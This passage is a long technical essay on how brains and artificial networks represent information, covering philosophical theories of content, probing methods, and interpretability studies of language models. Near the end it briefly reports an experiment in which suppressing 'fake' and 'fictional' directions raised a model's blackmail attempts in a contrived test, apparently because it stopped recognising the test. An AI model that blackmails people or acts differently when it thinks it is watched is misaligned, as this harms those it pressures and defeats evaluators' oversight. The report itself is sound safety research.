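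The frog's cells may correlate with warm weather as well as with flies, but the correlation with weather doesn't explain how snapping gets food into the frog's stomach. Requiring such an explanation rules out many candidate contents. The choice between "food" and "small dark thing" may depend on whether we describe the task as feeding or as catching small objects. Shea accepts some indeterminacy where two descriptions explain the behaviour equally well.

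Eliasmith also requires both sides, but defines them mathematically, as the encoding and decoding of his Neural Engineering Framework. He illustrates this with a model of a rat that explores an area and then runs straight back to its starting point. A bump of activity across 4,000 simulated neurons tracks the rat's position. The bump represents that position because the position causes it and because the rat uses it to choose its route home. Over a circular path, the bump drifted by 11%. A rat that relied on it would head for the wrong place, and both halves of the definition explain why this is a mistake about position.

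Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had raised a problem for theories on which a state's meaning depends on both its causes and its uses. If the two are independent, a state might be caused by water being wet and used in reasoning as if it meant that four is a prime number. Eliasmith replies that they are not independent in his framework, because a decoder estimates some function of the variable that the neurons encode. That is true when a modeller calculates the decoders from the current encoding. But an animal's connections reflect its past, and the glasses change the encoding before the connections can adjust.

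### What the glasses change

If the person keeps practising until every reach succeeds, the apple on the left still produces the same visual activity as it did at first, but the arm now goes left. The theories differ on what that activity represents.

| What fixes the content | First reaches | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information while the glasses are on | Left, correctly | Left, correctly |
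| Dretske's original learning period | Right, falsely | Still right, falsely |
| Millikan's successful responses | Right, falsely | Left, if learned successes count |
| Shea's task functions | Right, falsely | Left, because recent learning counts |
| Eliasmith's encoding and decoding | The encoding gives left, the old decoders give right | Left, correctly |

Dretske's early theory implies that every successful reach depends on a false representation, which is hard to accept. He could count the practice as a new learning period, but then he needs a rule for when such periods begin. Millikan and Shea have to accept that the same visual activity changes its content when something downstream changes. This is less strange than it sounds, because a word can change its meaning without changing its spelling.

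Baker and colleagues describe the first reaches as misuse, which they count as a kind of misrepresentation. On their account, the information about the apple is intact and in a usable format, but the system uses it to produce the wrong reach, so the error is in the reader. The recordings can't distinguish misuse from a false state, because the activity, the connections and the reach are the same under both descriptions.

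Misuse is the better description when a signal has several readers. Suppose the person practised with only the right hand, so that it now reaches correctly but the left hand still goes to the wrong side. If the activity represents "right" for one hand and "left" for the other, it is both false and true. It is simpler to say that the activity carries the apple's position and the left hand misuses it.

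### Two readers of one population

Two readers can also differ without either being mistaken. In the earlier example of two neurons with rates max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), suppose x is how far an object lies to the right of where an animal is looking. One target population could read x from the spikes to turn the eyes towards the object, which requires its side as well as its distance. Another could read |x| from the same spikes to start a head movement whenever the object is far to either side, which requires only the distance.

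Eliasmith would give this activity one content, x. He calls decoders "representational" if they return the encoded variable itself and "transformational" if they return some other function of it, so the population represents x and the second reader computes |x| from it. A good reason to prefer x is that it determines both firing rates, while |x| leaves open which of the two neurons fires. We can also compute |x| from x, but not x from |x|.

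But this reason doesn't single out x. Since x can be recovered from its cube, x³ also determines both firing rates. If a modeller calls x³ the encoded variable, its decoders become the representational ones and those for x become transformational. With only two neurons, linear decoding works better for x, because the decoders (1, −1) recover it exactly. The best linear estimate of x³ over the range from −1 to 1 is 0.6x, which gives 0.6 at x = 1, where x³ is 1. With many varied neurons, linear decoders could approximate both well. This ambiguity may be harmless, since x and x³ describe the same positions on different scales, but it shows that the label "representational" depends partly on the modeller's choice of variable.

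The problem is more serious if somebody cuts the connections to the first reader. Only |x| then affects anything downstream, but the encoding is the same and a researcher could still decode x, so Eliasmith's distinction still gives x as the content. Yet he also holds that content depends on how the system uses the information, and he warns against calling a neuron's content a face if the system can't use it to detect faces. By that standard, the activity should no longer represent which side the object is on.

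Errors help to decide what fixes the content. Suppose the object is at 0.6, on the right, but noise silences the first neuron and makes the second fire at 0.6. The eyes wrongly turn left, while the head-movement reader receives the correct distance. With both readers connected, we could say that the activity misrepresents x and that the head-movement reader is unaffected because it ignores the sign. We could also say that the activity has two contents, one false and one true. We have little reason to prefer one description to the other.

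With only the second reader connected, the noise does no harm. Anyone who says the activity still misrepresents the side is attributing a mistake that could never affect the animal. This suggests the rule that the activity represents the least detailed quantity from which all its readers can get what they need. In this example, that quantity is x with both readers connected and |x| with only the second. Anyone who defines content by the input will reject this rule, because it makes content depend on distant connections.

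It also works only when the readers' needs are closely related. Baker and colleagues mention an infant whose internal state makes it cry. The state may represent discomfort for the infant, but it represents a need for help in the larger system of infant and parent. Merging these into one content would be artificial, and they accept both.

### Is content only the scientist's gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan would not expect any of these theories to find the one true content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) reconstructs her argument and replies to it. Egan separates a scientific theory proper from the gloss that scientists add to make it easier to understand. Content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists classify internal states partly by their content and a natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, fixes that content.

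According to Egan, content fails both conditions. Scientists classify states by the mathematical functions they compute. For example, David Marr's theory of edge detection specifies a calculation on image brightness that would be the same if its inputs came from something else. A full explanation also includes the mechanism and what its states normally vary with. A face cell's activity varies with faces, face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line. Scientists choose "face" because it tells readers why the cell is interesting. On this view, "food" and "small dark thing" are two ways to present the same facts about the frog.

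Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They found that a face cell's response was close to a weighted sum of these 50 numbers. The weights were largest for shape in some cells and for appearance in others. The calculation was the same for both groups, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the groups by content.

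Egan could answer that the weights differ, so the mathematics already distinguishes the cells. Heemskerk replies that the weights explain nothing about recognising faces until someone specifies what each number measures. This is true, but Egan's full explanation already includes facts about what the cells vary with, which specify this, so the example alone does not refute her.

His second argument is better. He limits content to differences that earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode, so the system sets the limit regardless of what scientists find convenient to say. For example, a neuron might fire at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, while the neurons that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as 50. The animal then can't use this neuron to tell the colours apart, even though a researcher can do so from the recording.

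This shows that content need not be entirely a gloss, but it doesn't settle every dispute. Heemskerk suggests that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots, even if it is flies that help it feed. That favours Neander's answer, and again implies that the toad makes no error about the pellet. Heemskerk also acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode. They reconstructed faces from about 200 cells and proposed that the brain also reads the cells linearly, which still needs testing. By Heemskerk's own standard, even "face" is a gloss in their study, because they gave technical definitions of shape and appearance but not of a face.

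Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests asking what talk of representation does for scientists before trying to define it. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe a pin in a slot as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This lets them use what they know about the moon as a model of how the gears work, without deciding whether the pin really represents anything. If he is right, a scientist could use x to model one reader and |x| to model another without choosing the population's true content. The choice between these models is still more than a matter of communication, because a model can be wrong about the causal structure. Someone who wants to know what makes a frog's state false will still need a further answer.

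### Content in patterns across a population

These disputes usually assume that we know which part of the brain has the content. Burnston challenges a common version of that assumption, which he finds in Shea's book. In this version, separate parts of the brain carry separate contents, and the causal steps between them match the steps of an algorithm.

His main evidence is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched dots that varied in colour and direction of motion, and a cue indicated which feature should determine their eye movement. Most recorded prefrontal neurons responded to some combination of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers could separate these variables only by analysing patterns of activity across the whole population.

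A simplified example shows how this is possible. Let m be the motion, c the colour, and the firing rates of two neurons relative to baseline

r₁ = m + c and r₂ = m − c.

Each neuron's response mixes motion and colour. But r₁ + r₂ equals 2m and r₁ − r₂ equals 2c, so a reader that takes the sum responds only to motion, and one that takes the difference responds only to colour.

Mante and colleagues also trained an artificial network on the task. When colour was relevant, a brief pulse of motion disturbed the network's activity, which then returned to where it had been. A pulse of colour shifted the activity towards one of the choices, and the shift lasted. When motion was relevant, the effects were reversed. So the input could carry both features while only one of them affected the decision.

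A vehicle is the physical state or pattern that carries a content. Burnston proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and these effects together enable the system to perform its task. On this view, the prefrontal population can represent motion even on trials where colour determines the choice, because the task as a whole requires the monkey to use both.

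This is a convincing case against assigning each content to its own group of cells, but less so against Shea's theory as a whole. In the two-neuron example, the sum and the difference are separate patterns with separate effects, and Shea could treat each as a vehicle. Burnston also objects that all the variables are present throughout a trial, so there is no stage at which one content replaces another.

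He supports this with research on the orbitofrontal cortex, where some neurons seem to represent the value of the option a monkey has chosen. Laurence Hunt and colleagues found that the correlation with chosen value disappeared once they accounted for how quickly activity rose across the population. Activity rose faster when the options were valuable, so the apparent signal for chosen value could be a by-product of the decision process. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis found that activity in the same region switched back and forth between the values of the two options, with more switches when the values were close and the monkey took longer to decide.

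Burnston claims only a limited realism on this basis. The patterns he describes are closely tied to the environment and action, and he takes no position on whether the brain also has contents as determinate as those of words and sentences.

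## What does a probe of an artificial network show?

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network exactly, repeat any input and collect as many examples as they can label. This makes decoding a variable much easier than it is in a brain, so successful decoding is less surprising and needs more careful interpretation.

### Training a probe

A common test case is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. The label can depend on context. For example, "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes for this task on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word also reflects the words around it.

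To train such a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network and saves the activation vector h for each word. The network's own weights stay frozen. The simplest probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities:

p = softmax(Ah + b).

A contains the weights, b contains a constant for each label, and the softmax function makes the results positive and scales them to add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b to give the correct labels high probabilities. A more powerful probe puts a layer of hidden units in between,

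p = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h)),

which lets it combine activations nonlinearly. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences left out of the training. Hewitt and Liang trained on about 40,000 sentences with 45 possible labels, and their linear probe labelled 97.2% of the words in new sentences correctly.

If a probe's accuracy is well above what the researcher could achieve without the network, for example by always guessing the most common label, the activations carry information about the label and this kind of probe can extract it from similar text. Low accuracy shows only that this kind of probe failed with this much training data. The activations may still carry the information in another format, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable.

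### How much of the score is due to the probe?

A probe with many weights can learn a task itself. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech and score well even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "love" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

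| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a thousand hidden units to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real labels and by 21.6 on random ones. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer learned the random rule slightly better than the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, a common way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did little to improve selectivity.

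Selectivity can also change how we compare networks. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a similar network whose context-processing layers had never been trained. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe of the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

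### Information for which reader?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should simply use the most accurate probe they can find. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the label T. Any probe gives a lower limit on it,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

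where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average surprise at the true label, measured in bits. A better probe is less surprised, so its limit is closer to the true value. On this view, a probe that has "learned the task" has found information that was in the activations all along.

They also objected to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language involves remembering a lot about individual words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly.

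They accepted an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe of BERT, another language model, would reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to any two different sentences, so in principle someone could recover a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

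Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context added only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in five of eleven languages. The true gain from context can't be negative, so the results in the other six languages reflect the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. The researchers end by calling for a rigorous definition of how easily a reader can extract information.

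Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. Let V be the set of predictors available to a reader. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any of them can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can achieve without seeing it. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed Gaussian error, it measures how much of the variance in Y a linear regression explains.

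The earlier example of two light detectors shows how processing can increase usable information. There is an edge if exactly one detector is on, so uncertainty about the edge is 1 bit, and an unrestricted reader can remove all of it by reading the detectors. A linear probe of the kind described above can do no better than assign a probability of one half to every combination, so its usable information is 0. (A hard threshold can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but usable information depends on the probabilities assigned.) After the two cells compute max(0, r₁ − r₂) and max(0, r₂ − r₁), a linear probe of their outputs can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit.

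How powerful a probe should be then depends on which reader the researcher has in mind. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for a unit in the next layer, but a network with many layers left can compute much more than a weighted sum.

### What practice has kept

Researchers still use control tasks, usually adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when the researchers patched them in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position.

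One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, the same statistic as choice probability. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe with high selectivity may still be reading something that merely correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that presents selectivity as a standard baseline, therefore goes too far in saying that a high value indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by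 itself. The random labels depend on the identity of the word, which the activations contain, so success on them need not come from the probe alone.

The measure of usable information also remains in use, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) uses the point that activations can't contain more information than the input as part of a method for interpreting scores. The method compares a probe's score with a floor, the best prediction from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best prediction from all of it.

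Garg tested the method on small networks that combined the results of several simulated studies of one effect. The input gave each study's result and sampling error, but the network had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight the studies should receive, which depends on this hidden variation. When Garg switched to data in which sampling error dominated, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The activations seemed to become less informative about the target.

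But the ceiling had fallen too, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor, computed from the sampling errors alone, had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered was

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before, and
(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after.

The new data contained less information about the target, but the network had preserved about the same proportion of it.

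A drop in accuracy can also show that a probe never detected what it was trained to detect. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect false statements, and the word "not" appears in 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. A probe that only detects "not" will be right 90% of the time. If new data reverse the pattern, its accuracy falls to 10%. The researcher could have noticed the problem from the start, because a floor based on the words would already have been 90%. Garg applied text-based floors to published claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and their users' demographics. Some claims held up, but the text itself largely explained the results behind others.

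### Whose disc is it?

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict legal next moves using only sequences of legal moves, with no board or rules. The researchers then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty.

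Nonlinear probes decoded the board successfully, but linear probes did badly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on a network with random weights. These results suggested that the trained network had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used probes that distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), instead of black discs from white ones.

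| Probe | Accuracy in the earliest layer tested | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

All three also had to identify empty squares. Guessing the likeliest state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%, as the linear black-or-white probe did.

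It is easy to see why colour was hard to decode linearly. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain m and t separately, no weighted sum of the two gives their product. This is the light-detector problem again. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, and some of its success then comes from a computation that the network had no need to perform. Black and white play by the same rules, so the network can find legal moves from m alone.

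*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reached the same conclusion about the labels, with accuracies rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers. The original result was correct about what the probes could decode, but the inference that the format was nonlinear depended on describing the board from a spectator's point of view. Nobody has a general procedure for finding the right variables, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is not in a linear format.

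Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board information their probes decoded. They pushed the activations along a probe's direction to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it. In the second half of a game, however, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes could recover the whole board. Altering the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network may combine the board with quicker methods that need only part of it.

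### Stored linearly or read linearly?

The Othello result supported the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that researchers have defined the hypothesis inconsistently, and recommends that they specify which model, location inside the model, feature and data each claim covers.

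Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. (This is Nikhil Garg, not Pranjal Garg, who proposed the floor and ceiling.) Linear storage means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Linear access means that each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·f is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

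The vector that stores a feature and the probe vector that reads it can point in different directions. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe for "cat" must give 0 for "happy", so it is (1, −0.75), and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). A text about a happy cat produces the activations (1.6, 0.8), and both probes return 1. To make the network treat a text as more about cats, a researcher should add the storage vector (1, 0), which raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Adding the "cat" probe vector instead would raise "cat" by 1.56 and lower "happy" by 0.94. Nanda and colleagues pushed along their probe vectors and it worked, which suggests that the storage and probe vectors were reasonably well aligned in the Othello network.

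If there are more features than neurons, storing the features linearly no longer guarantees that a linear probe can read them accurately. For example, three features can be stored in two neurons along arrows 120° apart, with only one feature present at a time. A nonlinear reader can identify the feature exactly from the direction of the activity. The best linear probes return 2/3 for the feature that is present and −1/3 for each of the others, because each probe picks up interference from the other two features.

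Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons, d, a layer needs for m features when at most k are active at once. Older results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that if any decoder is allowed, it is enough for d to be of the order of

k log(m/k).

For linear probes, the new paper shows that a number of the order of

k² log m

is enough, and that at least the order of

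(k² / log k) log(m/k)

is necessary. If the number of active features doubles, the neurons needed for nonlinear decoding roughly double, while those needed for linear decoding roughly quadruple. Giving each probe a constant and an increasing activation function, as in a typical network unit, doesn't substantially change the result.

The paper proves its upper limit with random storage directions. By its formula, about 22,000 neurons are enough to read any of a million features with an error below 0.5 if at most ten features are active. For a billion features, this construction would need only about 33,000 neurons. With at most twenty active features, it would need about 88,000 neurons for a million features.

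A layer could therefore make far more features linearly readable than it has neurons. This result shows what is possible with well-chosen directions, and it wasn't measured in a trained network. It also doesn't imply that anything reads all those features. A next layer with 1,000 units computes only 1,000 weighted sums, so it can't extract a million features separately.

### Decodable but unused

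*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2021 that distinguish the information that can be decoded from a language network from the information the network uses. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode linguistic properties they don't need for their training task. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property does not necessarily correlate with how much the property matters to the network's behaviour.

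The argument about BERT helps explain why this happens. If a network's activations preserve the whole sentence, they encode many properties of the sentence that don't affect the network's answer. Training rewards correct answers, so it may put little pressure on the network to remove an unneeded property unless that property interferes with answering correctly.

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to erase it and see what happens, a method known as amnesic probing. In the simplest version, the researcher trains a linear probe, scales its weight vector w to length one, and removes that direction from the activations:

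h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Consider again two units with activations r₁ = m + c and r₂ = m − c, where m is motion and c is colour, and suppose the network's output depends only on r₁ + r₂. Probes can recover both variables perfectly, colour from (r₁ − r₂)/2 and motion from (r₁ + r₂)/2, but only motion affects the output. If m is 3 and c is 1, the activations are (4, 2). Erasing the colour direction changes them to (3, 3), so the colour probe returns 0, but the sum is still 6 and the output stays the same. Erasing the motion direction instead changes them to (1, −1), and the sum falls to 0.

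In a real network, if motion and colour usually rise together and the activations are noisy, the best probe for colour will also give some weight to the motion direction. Erasing the probe's direction will then disturb the output even if the network ignores colour. Linear erasure can also miss a property that the network uses, if that property is present only nonlinearly. A linear probe finds no edge in the two light detectors, so linear erasure has nothing to remove, but a later layer could still compute the edge and use it.

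## What does an artificial network read from its own activations?

A neuroscientist usually has to infer the connections through which later neurons read a population's activity. In an artificial network, a researcher can look up every connection weight, set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the computation. The researcher can therefore work out exactly which differences in one layer's activity can affect the next layer.

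### What the next layer ignores

Suppose a layer has two units that receive input from three earlier units with activations r₁, r₂ and r₃. The first computes r₁ + r₂ and the second computes r₂ + r₃, so the rows of the weight matrix W are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Activations of (4, 2, 3) give sums of 6 and 5. Adding (2, −2, 2) changes the activations to (6, 0, 5), but the sums stay the same.

The direction (1, −1, 1) is in the null space of W, so the layer cannot respond to changes along it, just as the muscles do not respond to output-null patterns in the motor cortex. A linear probe can detect the change by reading r₁ − r₂ + r₃, which rises from 5 to 11. If a variable moved the activity this way, the probe would recover it perfectly while the layer computed the same result for every value.

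The nonlinear function applied after the sums can keep further changes from affecting the output. If the first unit's output is max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 7), it is 0 when the sum is 5, 6 or 7, so raising or lowering a sum of 6 by 1 has no effect. The same changes alter the output when the sum is 8 or more.

Other parts of a network may read a direction that lies in one layer's null space. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so later layers can still read what an earlier one ignored. Components called attention heads can also copy it to later tokens. If a second reader in the small example computes r₁ − r₂, the two readers together ignore nothing, because their three weighted sums determine all three activations.

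A large model computes far more weighted sums than its residual stream has dimensions, so directions that nothing reads are probably rare. A more useful question is how strongly the later layers respond to each direction and how that response affects the output.

### Reading with the model's own decoder

A transformer contains one decoder for its residual stream. At the last layer, it multiplies the vector h by a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the resulting scores, or logits, determine the next token. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, turns an internal state into a ranked list of words without any labels or training. It works fairly well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, because it assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words.

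Researchers at the AI company Anthropic corrected for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). They measured how a small change in the vector at one layer changes the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts,

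J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

and applied the model's usual decoder to the result:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector. They call this the Jacobian lens. If J is the identity matrix, it reduces to the logit lens.

For example, suppose W_U has the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. The logit lens decodes an activation of (0.2, 0.9) as "dog". The Jacobian lens first turns it into (0.9, 0.2) and so decodes it as "cat", which is the word this activation would make the model more likely to produce.

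This decoder is better evidence of what the network reads than a trained probe is, because it comes from the network's own later layers. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. The Anthropic researchers found that it tended to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tuned lens uses regression, which picks up anything the later layers will work out from the current state, whereas the derivative used in this decoder picks up only the effects of a slight change in that state.

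The lens is still an approximation. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. It also works only for concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

Each row of W_U J is a vector for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without a further restriction these vectors could add up to almost any activation. The J-space is therefore restricted to activations that a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of a typical activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance.

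### What happens when a concept changes

The lens measures effects on words, so we would expect it to predict what a model is about to say. It also detects intermediate steps that the model leaves unspoken, which is more informative. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, answers "8". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

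The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

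Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers worked out the number from the animal. If the "spider" vector just contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but found that in some of his examples the two swaps were about equally effective. The evidence for a separate intermediate step is therefore good overall but not for every question.

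The researchers also built a probe-like vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over many texts that implied the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the swap on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
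|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the difference between one concept's activations and another's therefore had little direct effect on the answer, although a probe could have used any of it.

Whether a network uses a decodable variable can also depend on the task. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

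The lens decoded "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so decoding alone would not have revealed the difference between them. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the information along the vector that the researchers changed was usable in every task but used only in some. To continue in Spanish, the model must have relied on other information about the language, which the swap left intact.

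When many parts of a network need the same concept, it helps if they all read it in the same format. Nanda gives the example of a model that processes the name "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball" before the text has indicated whether the sport, the team or the city will matter. The concept therefore has to be available to whatever comes next. Two circuits that pass information only to each other could use a private direction instead. Consistent with this, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when applied at double strength.

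The weights show the same pattern. In the middle layers, the next block of units responded about ten times as strongly to the lens vectors as to random directions. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relayed these vectors reduced how often the model could report an artificially inserted concept, from 54% to 9%.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether language models have subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neuronal version, see close parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space, but also differences. In particular, the brain's workspace should have dedicated neurons and sustain its own activity through feedback, while the J-space consists of directions in ordinary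 units and lacks such feedback within a single pass through the network.

Nanda finds the evidence for a shared working memory convincing, but he trusts some of the interventions less than others. For example, the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a contrived opportunity to blackmail someone. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials, perhaps because the model no longer recognised the test. But removing the vectors may only have made the model less likely to write that the situation was a test, which would have affected what it wrote next.

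### How a model counts characters

The closest match to a neural population code comes from an earlier Anthropic study. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must compute the current line's length in characters, compare it with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In the main example, the current line has used 42 of 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model correctly starts a new line.

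A linear probe predicts the character count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, but the activations don't move along a straight line as the count increases. A linear probe would also get an R² of about 0.985 on 150 points spread evenly along a half circle, because one coordinate falls steadily from one end to the other.

To find the actual shape, the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The researchers also used dictionary learning, which describes activations as combinations of a few features from a very large learned set. Ten of the features have tuning curves for the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their ranges widen as the count grows. The features resemble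 the place cells of a rat on a narrow track.

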